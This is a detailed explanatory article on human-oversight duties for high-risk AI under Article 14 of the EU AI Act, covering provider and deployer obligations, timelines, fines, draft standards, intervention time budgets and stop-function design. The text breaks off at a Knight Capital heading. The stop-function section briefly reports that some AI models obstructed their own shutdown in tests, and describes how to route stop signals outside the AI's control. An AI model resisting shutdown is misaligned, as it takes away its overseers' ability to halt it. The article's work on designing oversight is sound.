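# Human oversight of high-risk AI under Article 14 of the EU AI Act: emergency stops, autonomy levels and confidence thresholds

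## What Article 14 requires, of whom and from when

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few practices, sets strict product requirements for "high-risk" systems, and places light duties or none on most other systems. Article 14, one of the high-risk requirements, requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can monitor them in use, set aside their outputs and stop them. The Act calls this human oversight.

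Engineers can provide human oversight by fitting a stop function, limiting how much the system does without a person, having it pass doubtful cases to a human reviewer, or requiring two people to confirm a result. Article 14 does not yet apply to any high-risk system, so no authority or court has had to decide whether a given arrangement is good enough. Evidence on these methods comes from experiments and from fields such as medicine, driving and trading, where humans have supervised automated systems for longer.

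### Which systems, and who is responsible

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes typical high-risk systems as including software that sorts CVs for recruiters, credit scoring that can lead to someone being refused a loan, exam scoring, and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. The surgical component is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product. An AI system falls into this category if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The other three examples are high-risk because of how they are used. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses listed within each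 area count.

The duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* reproduces this legal definition. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use, according to the definition quoted in the guide for deployers from VDE, the German electrical engineering association. When a bank buys a credit-scoring system, the software house is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The overseer is the person at the bank who watches the system and can overrule it. The Act has no single word for this person, only the phrase "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned".

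An organisation can become a provider without meaning to, by putting its own brand on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifying such a system, or using a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose. The law firm blog Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) gives the example of a company that creates an agent to sift CVs. That company must then meet all of a provider's obligations under Article 14, including designing the oversight, even if it has never trained a model.

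### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which follows the consolidated Act of 27 July 2026, has five paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Thorough testing before release and annual audits may be valuable, but neither is oversight in the sense of Article 14, which must be possible while the system is producing its rankings, scores or movements.

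Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when a system is used as the provider intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters in particular where such risks persist despite the other requirements in the same section of the Act, which cover risk management (Article 9), data quality (10), technical documentation (11), logging (12), transparency (13), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15). A provider therefore cannot make up for an inaccurate system by adding a reviewer. If the other safeguards work, the errors that reach the overseer are those that better data and testing failed to remove, and there is little reason to expect them to be easy to spot.

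Paragraph 3 makes the measures depend on the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. A recruiter may have a day to read a ranked list of candidates, while a surgical instrument can do harm in a fraction of a second. The same law covers both, and paragraph 3 is what allows the oversight to differ. The measures come in two types:

- those that the provider builds into the system before it goes on the market, "when technically feasible";
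- those that the provider specifies and the deployer then puts into practice, such as a rule about who reviews which cases.

The provider must identify the measure in both types. A deployer can add more, but the Act does not leave it to devise the oversight from scratch. The provider may use "either one or both" types, which is in tension with the words about technical feasibility. On one reading, a provider that could build a safeguard in must do so. On another, building it in is one of two permitted options, and a well-written instruction to the deployer is enough. The second reading is more literal, though paragraph 4 limits how far a provider can rely on it.

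That paragraph lists five things the overseer must be able to do, and the provider must supply the system in a form that makes them possible:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output even when it is wrong, above all where the system informs or recommends and a person decides;
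- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The first three abilities concern what the overseer knows, and the other two concern what the overseer can do. An instruction manual can help a good deal with the first three, but a provider will find it hard to meet all of paragraph 4 with documentation alone, because the overseer also needs a way to halt a running machine.

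The list requires the provider to enable the overseer to act, but it places no duty on the overseer to do so. A system's design could satisfy point (d) by offering a working override, even if nobody ever used it. Point (b) covers only awareness of automation bias, and a person can be aware of the bias and still have it.

Article 14 also does not generally require a person to approve each output before it takes effect, an arrangement engineers call human-in-the-loop. A provider may choose a human-on-the-loop design, in which the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in or reverse its actions, if that suits the risk. The exception is paragraph 5, which requires at least two people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before a deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply to police and border authorities where it is considered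 disproportionate under EU or national law.

### The instructions and the people

A system that people could oversee in principle still needs someone who knows how, and the Act splits this task between the two organisations.

Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the provider must write instructions for use that describe the oversight measures, including the technical features that help deployers interpret the system's outputs. The instructions must also give the expected level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, the known circumstances that may reduce accuracy or lead to risks, and, when appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. An overseer at a bank who learns from the instructions that a credit model performs worse on applicants with short credit histories can check the results for those applicants more closely.

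The deployer supplies the people. The European Commission's *Article 26* obliges it, in paragraph 2, to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority that the task demands, and to give them the support they need. Each of these can be missing on its own. A junior clerk may understand the system very well and have no authority to overrule it. A senior manager has the authority but perhaps no training on this system, and a trained reviewer with full authority lacks support if the day's workload leaves a few seconds for each case. (The Act does not define "support"; time is a natural part of it, but that is an interpretation.)

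Paragraph 3 of the same article lets the deployer organise its own resources to carry out the measures the provider has indicated. For example, the provider can specify that a competent person reviews all rejections, while the deployer decides whether to assign one specialist or a rota of twenty. The deployer must also use the system according to the instructions, monitor its operation, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use when it has reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it.

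*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, describes teams that assume an organisational chart is enough to show they meet the staffing duty. A chart shows who reports to whom, so it might be evidence of authority, one of the four things Article 26(2) requires, but it is not evidence of training, which is another.

The staffing duty in Article 26(2) is separate from the AI literacy rule in Article 4, though the two are easy to confuse. VDE, for example, explains the overseer's competence by reference to Article 4. The legislators softened Article 4 in 2026, so providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The wording of Article 26(2) did not change, so deployers still need overseers with the necessary competence,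 whatever level that turns out to be.

### What the legislators left open

Article 14 leaves the required level of oversight mostly open. It does not define "effectively", and it requires the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", with no test for either word. It sets no confidence score below which a case must go to a person and no time within which an overseer must be able to respond. It also has no scale of autonomy levels, although autonomy is one of the three factors that decide how much oversight a system needs. The only number in the article is the two people required by paragraph 5. Other parts of the Act do set figures, such as six months for keeping logs and 48 hours for police to seek authorisation for certain biometric searches.

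This vagueness is defensible because no single response time could suit both an exam-scoring system and a surgical robot, and a fixed figure would soon be out of date. But if a deployer inserts known errors into its reviewers' queue and finds that they catch six out of ten, neither the deployer nor an inspector can tell from Article 14 whether that is effective oversight.

Two kinds of document could narrow the gap. The first is the harmonised standard, a European technical standard. Providers who follow one are presumed to comply once the EU's Official Journal has cited it. The standardisation bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a set of these for the AI Act. Data Protection Report noted in May 2026 that drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management had reached public enquiry and that most of the others were still in preparation. None of those three drafts is about human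 oversight.

The other is guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive. Article 96 already required the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 14. The 2026 amendments added Article 26 to that list, so the guidelines must now also cover deployers' obligations. The amended article gives no date for this part of the guidance.

### Why a human in the loop does not take a system out of the category

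The Commission's work so far concerns an earlier step, deciding whether a system is high-risk. On 19 May 2026 it published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, in three parts: general principles, Annex I products and Annex III uses. The important passage for oversight is a short one in the Annex III part.

The European Commission holds that a system can be high-risk under Annex III even if it only advises and a person takes the decision. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. A system intended to rank job applicants has that purpose whether or not a recruiter reads the list before sending the invitations. The draft adds that human oversight is a requirement the Act places on systems that are already high-risk. If promising oversight were enough to escape the category, a provider could use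 one obligation to avoid all of them.

Human involvement does keep a minor role. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that falls under an Annex III use if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of an activity that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
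- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

What people do around the system can help show that its task is narrow or preparatory. But the provider cannot obtain the exemption "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", and a system that profiles individuals can never qualify for it.

Data Protection Report highlights employment examples in which small differences can decide whether a program is high-risk. A program that writes a job description from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications may be exempt. If it works out the required qualifications itself from a rough description of the post, it falls outside the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. Programs that extract data from CVs or schedule interviews can be exempt, although their providers must still document the assessment and register the system. A program that scores applicants' answers is high-risk.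 Where several components, including linked AI agents, together serve a high-risk purpose, the Commission would treat them as one system, even if some of them would qualify for the exemption alone.

These guidelines are drafts, and the consultation on them ran until 23 June 2026. Even the final version will not be binding because, as the European Commission acknowledges in the general part, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. In the same part, the Commission promises separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the duties of providers and deployers. By early December 2026, neither the final classification guidelines nor those on the requirements appear to have been published. The position on human involvement seems unlikely to change much, since it follows closely from how Article 6 and Annex III work. There is no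 official guidance yet on what makes oversight effective.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, which led to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026. According to its recitals, the explanatory part of the regulation, the rules were delayed because the standards, the guidance and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were not ready on time. The omnibus changed when Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply, and for some products whether they apply directly, but it left their wording unchanged.

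| Type of system | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment, credit and exams | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | 2 August 2027, under the AI Act | By 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation |
| Systems already on the market, intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
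| Other systems already on the market | Only after a significant design change | Only after a significant design change |

The rule in the last row could keep many systems outside Article 14 for years. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the application date only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. "Operators" includes deployers, so without such a change, neither the provider's design duty nor the deployer's staffing duty under Article 26(2) applies.

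Under Recital 39, the exemption applies to a type and model rather than to each individual copy. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a recruitment system in November 2027 can still sell the same model in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, provided the design stays the same. Any significant design change triggers all the obligations, including conformity assessment. The exemption may not last long for software that its provider often retrains or rebuilds, but the Act does not specify how much retraining counts as a significant change.

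The second sentence of Article 111(2) requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030 "in any case". This deadline appears to cover only systems already on the market, because the sentence directly follows the exemption for those systems and sets an end to it. A benefits agency that buys a newly launched eligibility system in 2028 should therefore expect Article 14 to apply from the start. Cooley, a law firm, presents the deadline more broadly in its overview of the omnibus, as applying to every high-risk system intended for public authorities.

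Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery. The omnibus moved the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Only a few of the AI Act's provisions apply to products under Section B, and Articles 13, 14 and 26 are not among them. Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the relevant requirements in the AI Act's section on high-risk systems, which includes Article 14, so makers of AI-enabled machines should end up with a similar design duty. It is less certain that deployers will have similar duties, because Article 26 is in a different section and the omnibus does not list it among the provisions that the new machinery rules must reflect.

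A similar but smaller change may affect products that stay in Section A, such as medical devices. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, specifying where a product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does. In those cases the Commission may limit how particular requirements apply, including Article 14, provided the overall level of protection does not fall.

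### Fines

Once the rules apply, a provider whose system fails Article 14 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act Article 99*, an online guide for deployers from Agent Liability EU, explains that the same maximum applies to breaches of the deployer's duties under Article 26. A company that appoints untrained overseers therefore faces the same maximum fine as one that builds a system nobody can stop. The maximum for prohibited practices is higher, at €35 million or 7%.

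For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and the omnibus extended this to "small mid-caps", the next size up. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now risks a fine of at most €3 million for a breach of Article 14, rather than the €15 million possible under the ordinary rule.

National authorities will do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is solely responsible for systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider, or another company in the same group, also developed. Exceptions include Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. The AI Office would, for example, supervise a model developer that sells a recruitment agent built on its own model. It can also impose daily penalty payments on a company that refuses an inspection or ignores an order to correct a fault.

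## Choosing oversight measures by how fast harm can occur

Article 14 requires oversight measures to fit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use, but it gives no method for choosing them. Providers must work out specific measures themselves, such as an alarm, an override button or a weekly check of fifty files. The closest thing to an official method is prEN 18229-3, a draft harmonised European standard on human oversight that the standards bodies sent out for comment in summer 2026.

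DIN, the German standards institute, publishes the contents list of its edition of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) but charges for the full text. The first three headings under "Risk-management integration" form a sensible order of work: identify risk scenarios, establish the reaction timeframe, then select and document the measures. Further headings cover cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and "overload and conflict".

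A risk scenario has to be specific before a provider can estimate when the harm would occur. Instead of "bias in recruitment", a provider could write that "the system ranks applicants with career breaks below equally qualified ones, and the recruiter stops reading after the twentieth name", which identifies who loses out and when. The harm in this scenario occurs when the recruiter sends the invitations, so any correction has to come before then.

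Choosing oversight measures belongs with the rest of the provider's risk analysis. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) describes oversight as a risk control that the provider must implement and verify within its risk management system.

### Three types of measure

The draft has headings for three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The headings don't define these categories, but their ordinary meaning gives a fair idea of how they differ.

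In a retrospective review, a person examines outputs after the system has produced them. An exam board that marks essays with AI can ask teachers to re-mark a sample before it issues certificates, and to re-mark the whole batch if the sample shows problems. This protects the candidates only while the board can still change their marks, and after that the review can help only next year's candidates. A review can also reveal patterns that nobody would see in a single case. For example, if the AI gave three hundred candidates writing in a second language lower marks than the teachers did, that would point to a fault.

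With alert-triggered intervention, the overseer can do other work until a signal arrives. Suppose a system sorts emergency calls by urgency and alerts a supervisor whenever it gives the lowest priority to a caller who mentioned chest pain. The supervisor can move the call up before the ambulance goes elsewhere. One supervisor can cover many calls this way, but will get no alert if the system misjudges a symptom that nobody anticipated and wrote a rule for.

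Continuous monitoring means a person watches the system while it runs, as a surgeon watches a robotic instrument. The surgeon does not depend on an alarm and may spot a problem the designers did not anticipate. But monitoring takes one person's full attention, which tends to fade when nothing goes wrong for a long time.

Continuous monitoring would be a poor choice for the exam board, even though it sounds like the strictest of the three. A teacher watching a thousand marks a minute would learn very little.

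### A time budget

A person can prevent a particular harm only if the whole response finishes before the harm occurs. In a hypothetical example with plausible figures, an AI system that controls the pressure in a district heating network opens a valve too far. An alert sounds after 2 seconds, and the operator needs 6 seconds to notice it, 15 to work out what is wrong and 3 to close the valve, for a total of 26 seconds. If the pipe bursts 20 seconds after the valve opens, the operator closes the valve 6 seconds too late.

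The general condition is:

time to alert + time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time to harm

The left-hand side should also include the machine's response time. If the valve takes four seconds to close after the operator presses the button, the total is 30 seconds.

Better equipment does not rescue this design, as a comparison of three arrangements shows:

| Arrangement | Alert | Noticing | Diagnosis | Action | Total |
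|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 2 s | 6 s | 15 s | 3 s | 26 s |
| Instant alert and instant action | 0 s | 6 s | 15 s | 0 s | 21 s |
| Operator closes the valve at every alarm, without a diagnosis | 2 s | 6 s | 0 s | 3 s | 11 s |

Even if the alarm and the button work perfectly, the operator closes the valve one second too late. Skipping the diagnosis would bring the total to nine seconds under the 20-second limit, but an operator who closes the valve at every alarm without asking why contributes no judgement. A pressure switch would do the same job in a fraction of a second, whether or not anyone was at the desk.

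Human intervention therefore cannot be the safeguard against this burst, so the network needs an automatic limit, such as a relief valve or a fixed pressure cap that applies whatever the AI system commands. VDE says providers must build in constraints that the system cannot override, although Article 14 does not mention them. An automatic limit is arguably not human oversight, and fits more naturally under the risk management duty in Article 9. Engineers still choose the maximum pressure, and the operator decides when it is safe to restart. The system also needs a stop function and a safe state, even if neither would prevent this accident.

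The draft's heading on technical infeasibility shows that the drafters expected such cases. How much a provider must do to prove infeasibility matters, because a provider that never tried to make the alarm faster or the display clearer could also claim that nobody could have reacted in time.

An earlier warning sometimes gives the operator enough time to intervene. If a sensor on the pump shows trouble ten seconds before the valve opens, and the alert follows two seconds later, the operator has 30 seconds to respond and needs 26, a margin of only four seconds. The 6 seconds allowed for noticing the alert might be typical of an attentive operator in the afternoon, but at four in the morning it might take 11, raising the total to 31 seconds, more than the time available. A provider should plan for a slow but realistic response, since a design that works for the average operator will fail for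 many of the others. Response times measured in similar work, such as drivers taking back control of an automated car, are a better basis than an engineer's guess.

### When there are days to react

A decision about benefits leaves far more time. Suppose an AI system recommends on Monday morning that an agency stop a family's housing support, and the next payment is due on Friday morning. A caseworker needs 20 minutes to read the file, and the agency has four working days to catch a mistake. A caseworker's review can therefore be the safeguard, and nobody needs to watch the system as it runs.

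In a case like this, the time budget should run to the date the rent is due, not to the end of the appeal period. The agency may be able to reverse its decision for weeks after Friday, but the family may miss the rent before it does.

The time a file waits to be read counts as well. If the system produces 600 such recommendations on Monday morning and each takes 20 minutes to read, reading them all takes 200 hours. A caseworker who works eight hours a day has 32 hours before Friday, so the agency needs seven caseworkers working on nothing else. With three, most of the files will still be unread when the payments stop. This problem presumably belongs under "overload and conflict".

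More time to intervene allows a better check, but it does not make a harm such as losing a home any less serious. The caseworker can read the whole file and telephone the family, while the operator in the control room can do little more than press a button.

One system may need several measures, because each scenario has its own time budget. In the heating network, a burst pipe calls for an automatic limit. If the water temperature rises slowly over an hour, an alert leaves the operator plenty of time to respond. If the system keeps sending too little heat to one district during cold spells, someone may notice the fault only when reviewing a winter's records.

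### Writing it down, and who supplies the seconds

For each scenario, a useful record would state the time to harm, the source of every figure in the time budget, the chosen measure and the remaining risk. Some of this is already compulsory because, as VDE points out, the technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures. The draft standard has separate headings for technical documentation and for the instructions for use.

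The instructions matter because the provider controls only part of the time budget. It can build an alarm that sounds within 2 seconds, but allowing 6 seconds for someone to notice it assumes that somebody is in the room. If the deployer sends the alarms to a shared e-mail inbox, noticing one can take an hour. A provider whose calculation depends on a staffed control room should therefore say so in the instructions and state the number of seconds.

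DIN's contents list has headings on measures that the deployer implements, including one on notifications and one called "Limitations on residual risk". Article 14(3) does not settle whether a provider that could build in a safeguard may leave it to the deployer instead, and the second heading bears on that question. If the final standard limits how much risk a provider can pass on to the deployer, providers who want to rely on the standard will have less use for a reading of Article 14(3) that lets them leave such safeguards to the deployer.

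### How the draft came about

At first, a single standard was to cover human oversight, logging and transparency. A record at ISS, the Serbian standards institute, describes this earlier text, prEN 18229-1, whose comment period closed in November 2024. VDE was still describing one combined standard in February 2026.

The separation followed within a few months. ISS (2026) recorded Part 3 as a new project on 11 March, then covering "transparency and human oversight". By the end of May, transparency had also been removed, and DIN had opened a project for Part 3 on human oversight alone. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the May draft of Part 1, retains only logging. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in an online catalogue of technology standards, lists transparency as the subject of Part 2.

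The Serbian record doesn't include a reason for the split. One possible cause is a review in February 2025, when about a dozen officials from the European Commission and its research centre went through all the draft standards for the AI Act. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. Splitting an overloaded document would be a natural response, though the new project came a year later.

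BSI published *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the British edition of the new draft, on 30 July 2026. DIN published the German edition on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. The standards bodies now have to deal with the comments and finish the text, which the Commission then assesses and, if satisfied, cites in the Official Journal. No final version appears to have been published by early December 2026, a year before Article 14 applies to the first high-risk systems.

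### What a provider can rely on until then

A provider that follows the draft in full gains no legal protection, because the presumption of compliance depends on citation in the Official Journal. In February 2026, the European Commission confirmed to the European Ombudsman that the Journal had not yet cited any standards for the AI Act. The draft on logging has a warning on its cover that the text may change without notice and should not be referred to as a European Standard.

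A standard can also be finished without being cited. The quality management standard from the same set is further ahead, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) already lists it as EN 18286:2026, without the "pr" that marks a draft.

For now, a provider has to rely on the wording of Article 14 and its own evidence. The draft is still useful as a checklist, because a company that has worked through scenarios, reaction times and overload will have something to show an inspector, whatever happens to the draft. The company would still have to argue that its measures are effective.

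The European Commission acknowledged in the same reply that the delay worried it, and said it could issue guidance to fill the gap. It was not planning to write "common specifications", the substitute rules that Article 41 of the Act allows it to adopt, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

For that assessment the Commission will use a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. A time budget suits these criteria quite well, because two laboratories can time operators in the same way, while "effective oversight" is much harder to test. The checklist also asks for requirements on the design and properties of the product, and not on an organisation's competence or resources. This makes it unlikely that the standard will tell the benefits agency how many caseworkers to employ. (It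 is not obvious how the draft's heading on the competence of people who review biometric matches fits with that rule.)

Standards will help deployers less than providers, because the Commission's request to the standards bodies covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act but not Article 26, which requires deployers to appoint competent overseers. A bank could buy a credit-scoring system that follows every cited standard and still have to show, without any presumption in its favour, that its own staff can oversee it.

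### The international draft

An international document on the same subject, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, became a draft international standard in November 2025. The German comment period ran until 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025). The draft covers human control and monitoring of AI systems and is for all types of organisations, according to ISS's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). It may therefore be more useful to deployers than the European draft, which is mainly for organisations that put systems on the market or into service.

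However, it offers guidance, and following it would not create a presumption of conformity with Article 14. The European Commission previously found ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty. The standard and the Act differed on what "risk" means and on what the management system is for. This suggests that the Commission will not accept an international standard merely because it covers the same subject.

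### The Ombudsman's request

A cited standard will largely determine what "effective" oversight means in practice, so it matters who writes it. The experts who do so sit on JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominated the committee, and it wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes.

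The European Commission replied that industry expertise was necessary, and cited a survey by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness. According to the survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts together make up more than half of the committee. But the Commission also said that it has no official statistics on participation, and that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Outsiders therefore cannot check either claim. They also cannot find out who argued for what in, for example, the clause on infeasible intervention, because the committee's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

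The dispute is partly legal. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission reads the ruling as applying only once a standard has been cited, so that drafts, agendas and minutes can stay confidential. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Members of the public can already comment on a draft during the public enquiry, as they could on prEN 18229-3 last summer.

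On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The decision also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more open procedures and added a series of suggestions. Two days later, the Ombudsman publicised the request in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The suggestions do not bind the Commission, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own confidentiality rules, so any change depends largely on whether the Commission can persuade them.

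## Stop functions and safe states

Under Article 14(4)(e), the overseer must be able to intervene in a system's operation, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Read literally, the "or" lets a provider offer a way to intervene, such as a control that lowers a spending limit, without a way to halt the system. In its non-binding guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) takes the stricter view that every system must have a mechanism for immediate deactivation, whatever its autonomy level. Providers would be wise to follow this reading, because lowering a limit has no effect if the limit has stopped working.

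The stop does not have to be a physical button. A phone call to a control room that can disconnect the system might count as a "similar procedure" if someone answers before the harm occurs.

The Act does not define "safe state". The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), defines it as a state that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Any uncertain state counts as unsafe.

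Stopping a system does not necessarily make it safe. If a surgical robot freezes with an instrument inside the patient, the patient is not safe until the surgeon can withdraw the instrument. According to ISO/IEC, a system can be in a safe state while failing at its task, or in an unsafe state while operating exactly as specified.

### How machines stop

Makers of industrial machinery have dealt with this problem for decades. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The last column of the table adds a rough software equivalent for each, which the standard does not cover.

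| Category | What happens to the machine | Rough equivalent in software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off at once | End the program and cut off its access immediately |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the power goes off | Let the program finish or undo the current step, then end it |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | Pause the program, leaving it loaded and connected |

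A circular saw's blade may keep spinning for several seconds after a category 0 stop cuts the power. A category 1 stop can be quicker because the motor brakes the blade before the power goes off. But if a robot arm is holding a car door by suction, either stop may drop the door, because both end with the power off. A category 2 stop avoids this by leaving the power on, but the machine can then start moving again if its controls fail. An emergency stop must therefore be category 0 or 1, and the designer has to find a way to hold the door without power, such as a valve that traps the vacuum.

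ISO 13850 sets out the principles for emergency stops. A single human action must trigger the stop, which must be available at all times and take priority over every other function in every operating mode. The stop command stays in force until someone resets it by hand. The reset must not restart the machine; restarting requires a separate, deliberate command. An emergency stop only supplements other protective measures, so a manufacturer cannot use one as a substitute for guarding a blade.

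Neither standard applies to a program that scores loan applicants, and AI in machinery will come under the Machinery Regulation instead of Article 14. The categories are still useful for software, because a designer who uses them has to specify what happens between the command and the halt. Category 0 is often not the most cautious choice. For example, if someone ends a program after it has taken €500 from one account but before it has added the money to another, the €500 is missing from both.

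### From the button to the restart

ISO/IEC requires a controllable system to present its state to the person in control, and to accept and carry out instructions that change that state. Each instruction enters at a "control point", which can be a function in the program, a physical switch or a subsystem that receives signals. In this model, the AI and its controls are two connected systems, and control always comes from outside the AI.

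A provider then has to decide who can trigger the stop. Someone with that power must be on duty whenever the system is running. If an unnecessary stop would do little harm, it makes sense to let junior staff stop the system without asking anyone. For example, pausing the ranking of job applications for an hour does almost no damage. If stopping the system is dangerous, the designer might restrict the stop to trained staff or offer a milder intervention first.

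The stop signal has to reach the system by a path that the AI does not control. The operating system can end the program, a network gateway can block its traffic, or an outside service can withdraw its access. If the stop command instead has to wait in the model's message queue, the fault that makes a stop necessary may also prevent it. ISO/IEC uses the term "out of control state" for a system that can no longer receive or execute control instructions, for example because communications have failed. Some AI models have obstructed their own shutdown in tests, so a model should not have permission to change the stop mechanism.

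Software engineers avoid half-finished actions by making each action atomic, meaning that either all of it happens or none does. A database can treat both halves of the €500 transfer as one transaction and restore the first account if the second half never happens. This works within a single database, but not for an e-mail that the recipient has already read or a payment that another bank has already credited.

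The overseer therefore needs a list of what the system has done since the fault began and which of those actions staff can still reverse. An administrator can restore a deleted record from a backup, but recovering a mistaken payment may depend on the recipient, and nobody can take back a dose of insulin. When an action is hard or impossible to reverse, delaying it may help more than a faster stop button. If a system holds each outgoing e-mail for ten minutes, a stop during that time can also cancel the e-mail.

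After a stop, something else has to do the system's work. AESIA combines immediate deactivation with a business continuity plan for restoring the process the system supports. ISO/IEC describes the handover as a transfer of control, in which one controller releases the control points and another takes them over, possibly with a confirmation. Without a confirmation, a system could pass control to someone who is not there to take it.

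Many servers run a supervising program that restarts any software that ends unexpectedly. This is useful after a crash, but it can bring a faulty AI system back seconds after someone has stopped it. The stop function should therefore also prevent restarts until a named person allows them, just as a machine needs a separate start command after its emergency stop is reset.

### The kill function in trading

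*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) already requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The firms must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, because otherwise they could not cancel only one algorithm's orders.

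A firm with many separate systems can combine switches and procedures instead of using one button for all of them, according to *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. A single decision must still be enough to withdraw all orders, or any subset, immediately.

CQG's *Emergency Controls*, a help page for a trading platform, describes one way to build a stop function. The user can cancel orders by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm, but must then confirm the request. A machine's emergency stop has no confirmation step. The step is defensible on a trading screen, where cancelling the wrong customer's orders also does damage, but it takes time, and someone in a panic may miss it.

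Cancelling orders does not stop the algorithm from sending new ones, and it does not undo completed trades. The regulation's business continuity rules address both problems by requiring firms to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm or trading system, and other ways to manage their outstanding orders and positions. A shutdown must not create disorderly trading conditions. Firms must review and test these arrangements every year.

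The same regulation requires compliance staff to have access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does. Real-time alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. Firms must also limit how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy. Once it reaches the limit, the system switches off automatically and stays off until a designated member of staff re-enables it.

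Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), trading venues also operate a kill function, which they can use at a firm's request when the firm is technically unable to delete its own orders. For other kinds of AI system, a bank or cloud company could provide a similar outside stop if the deployer arranged it beforehand.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

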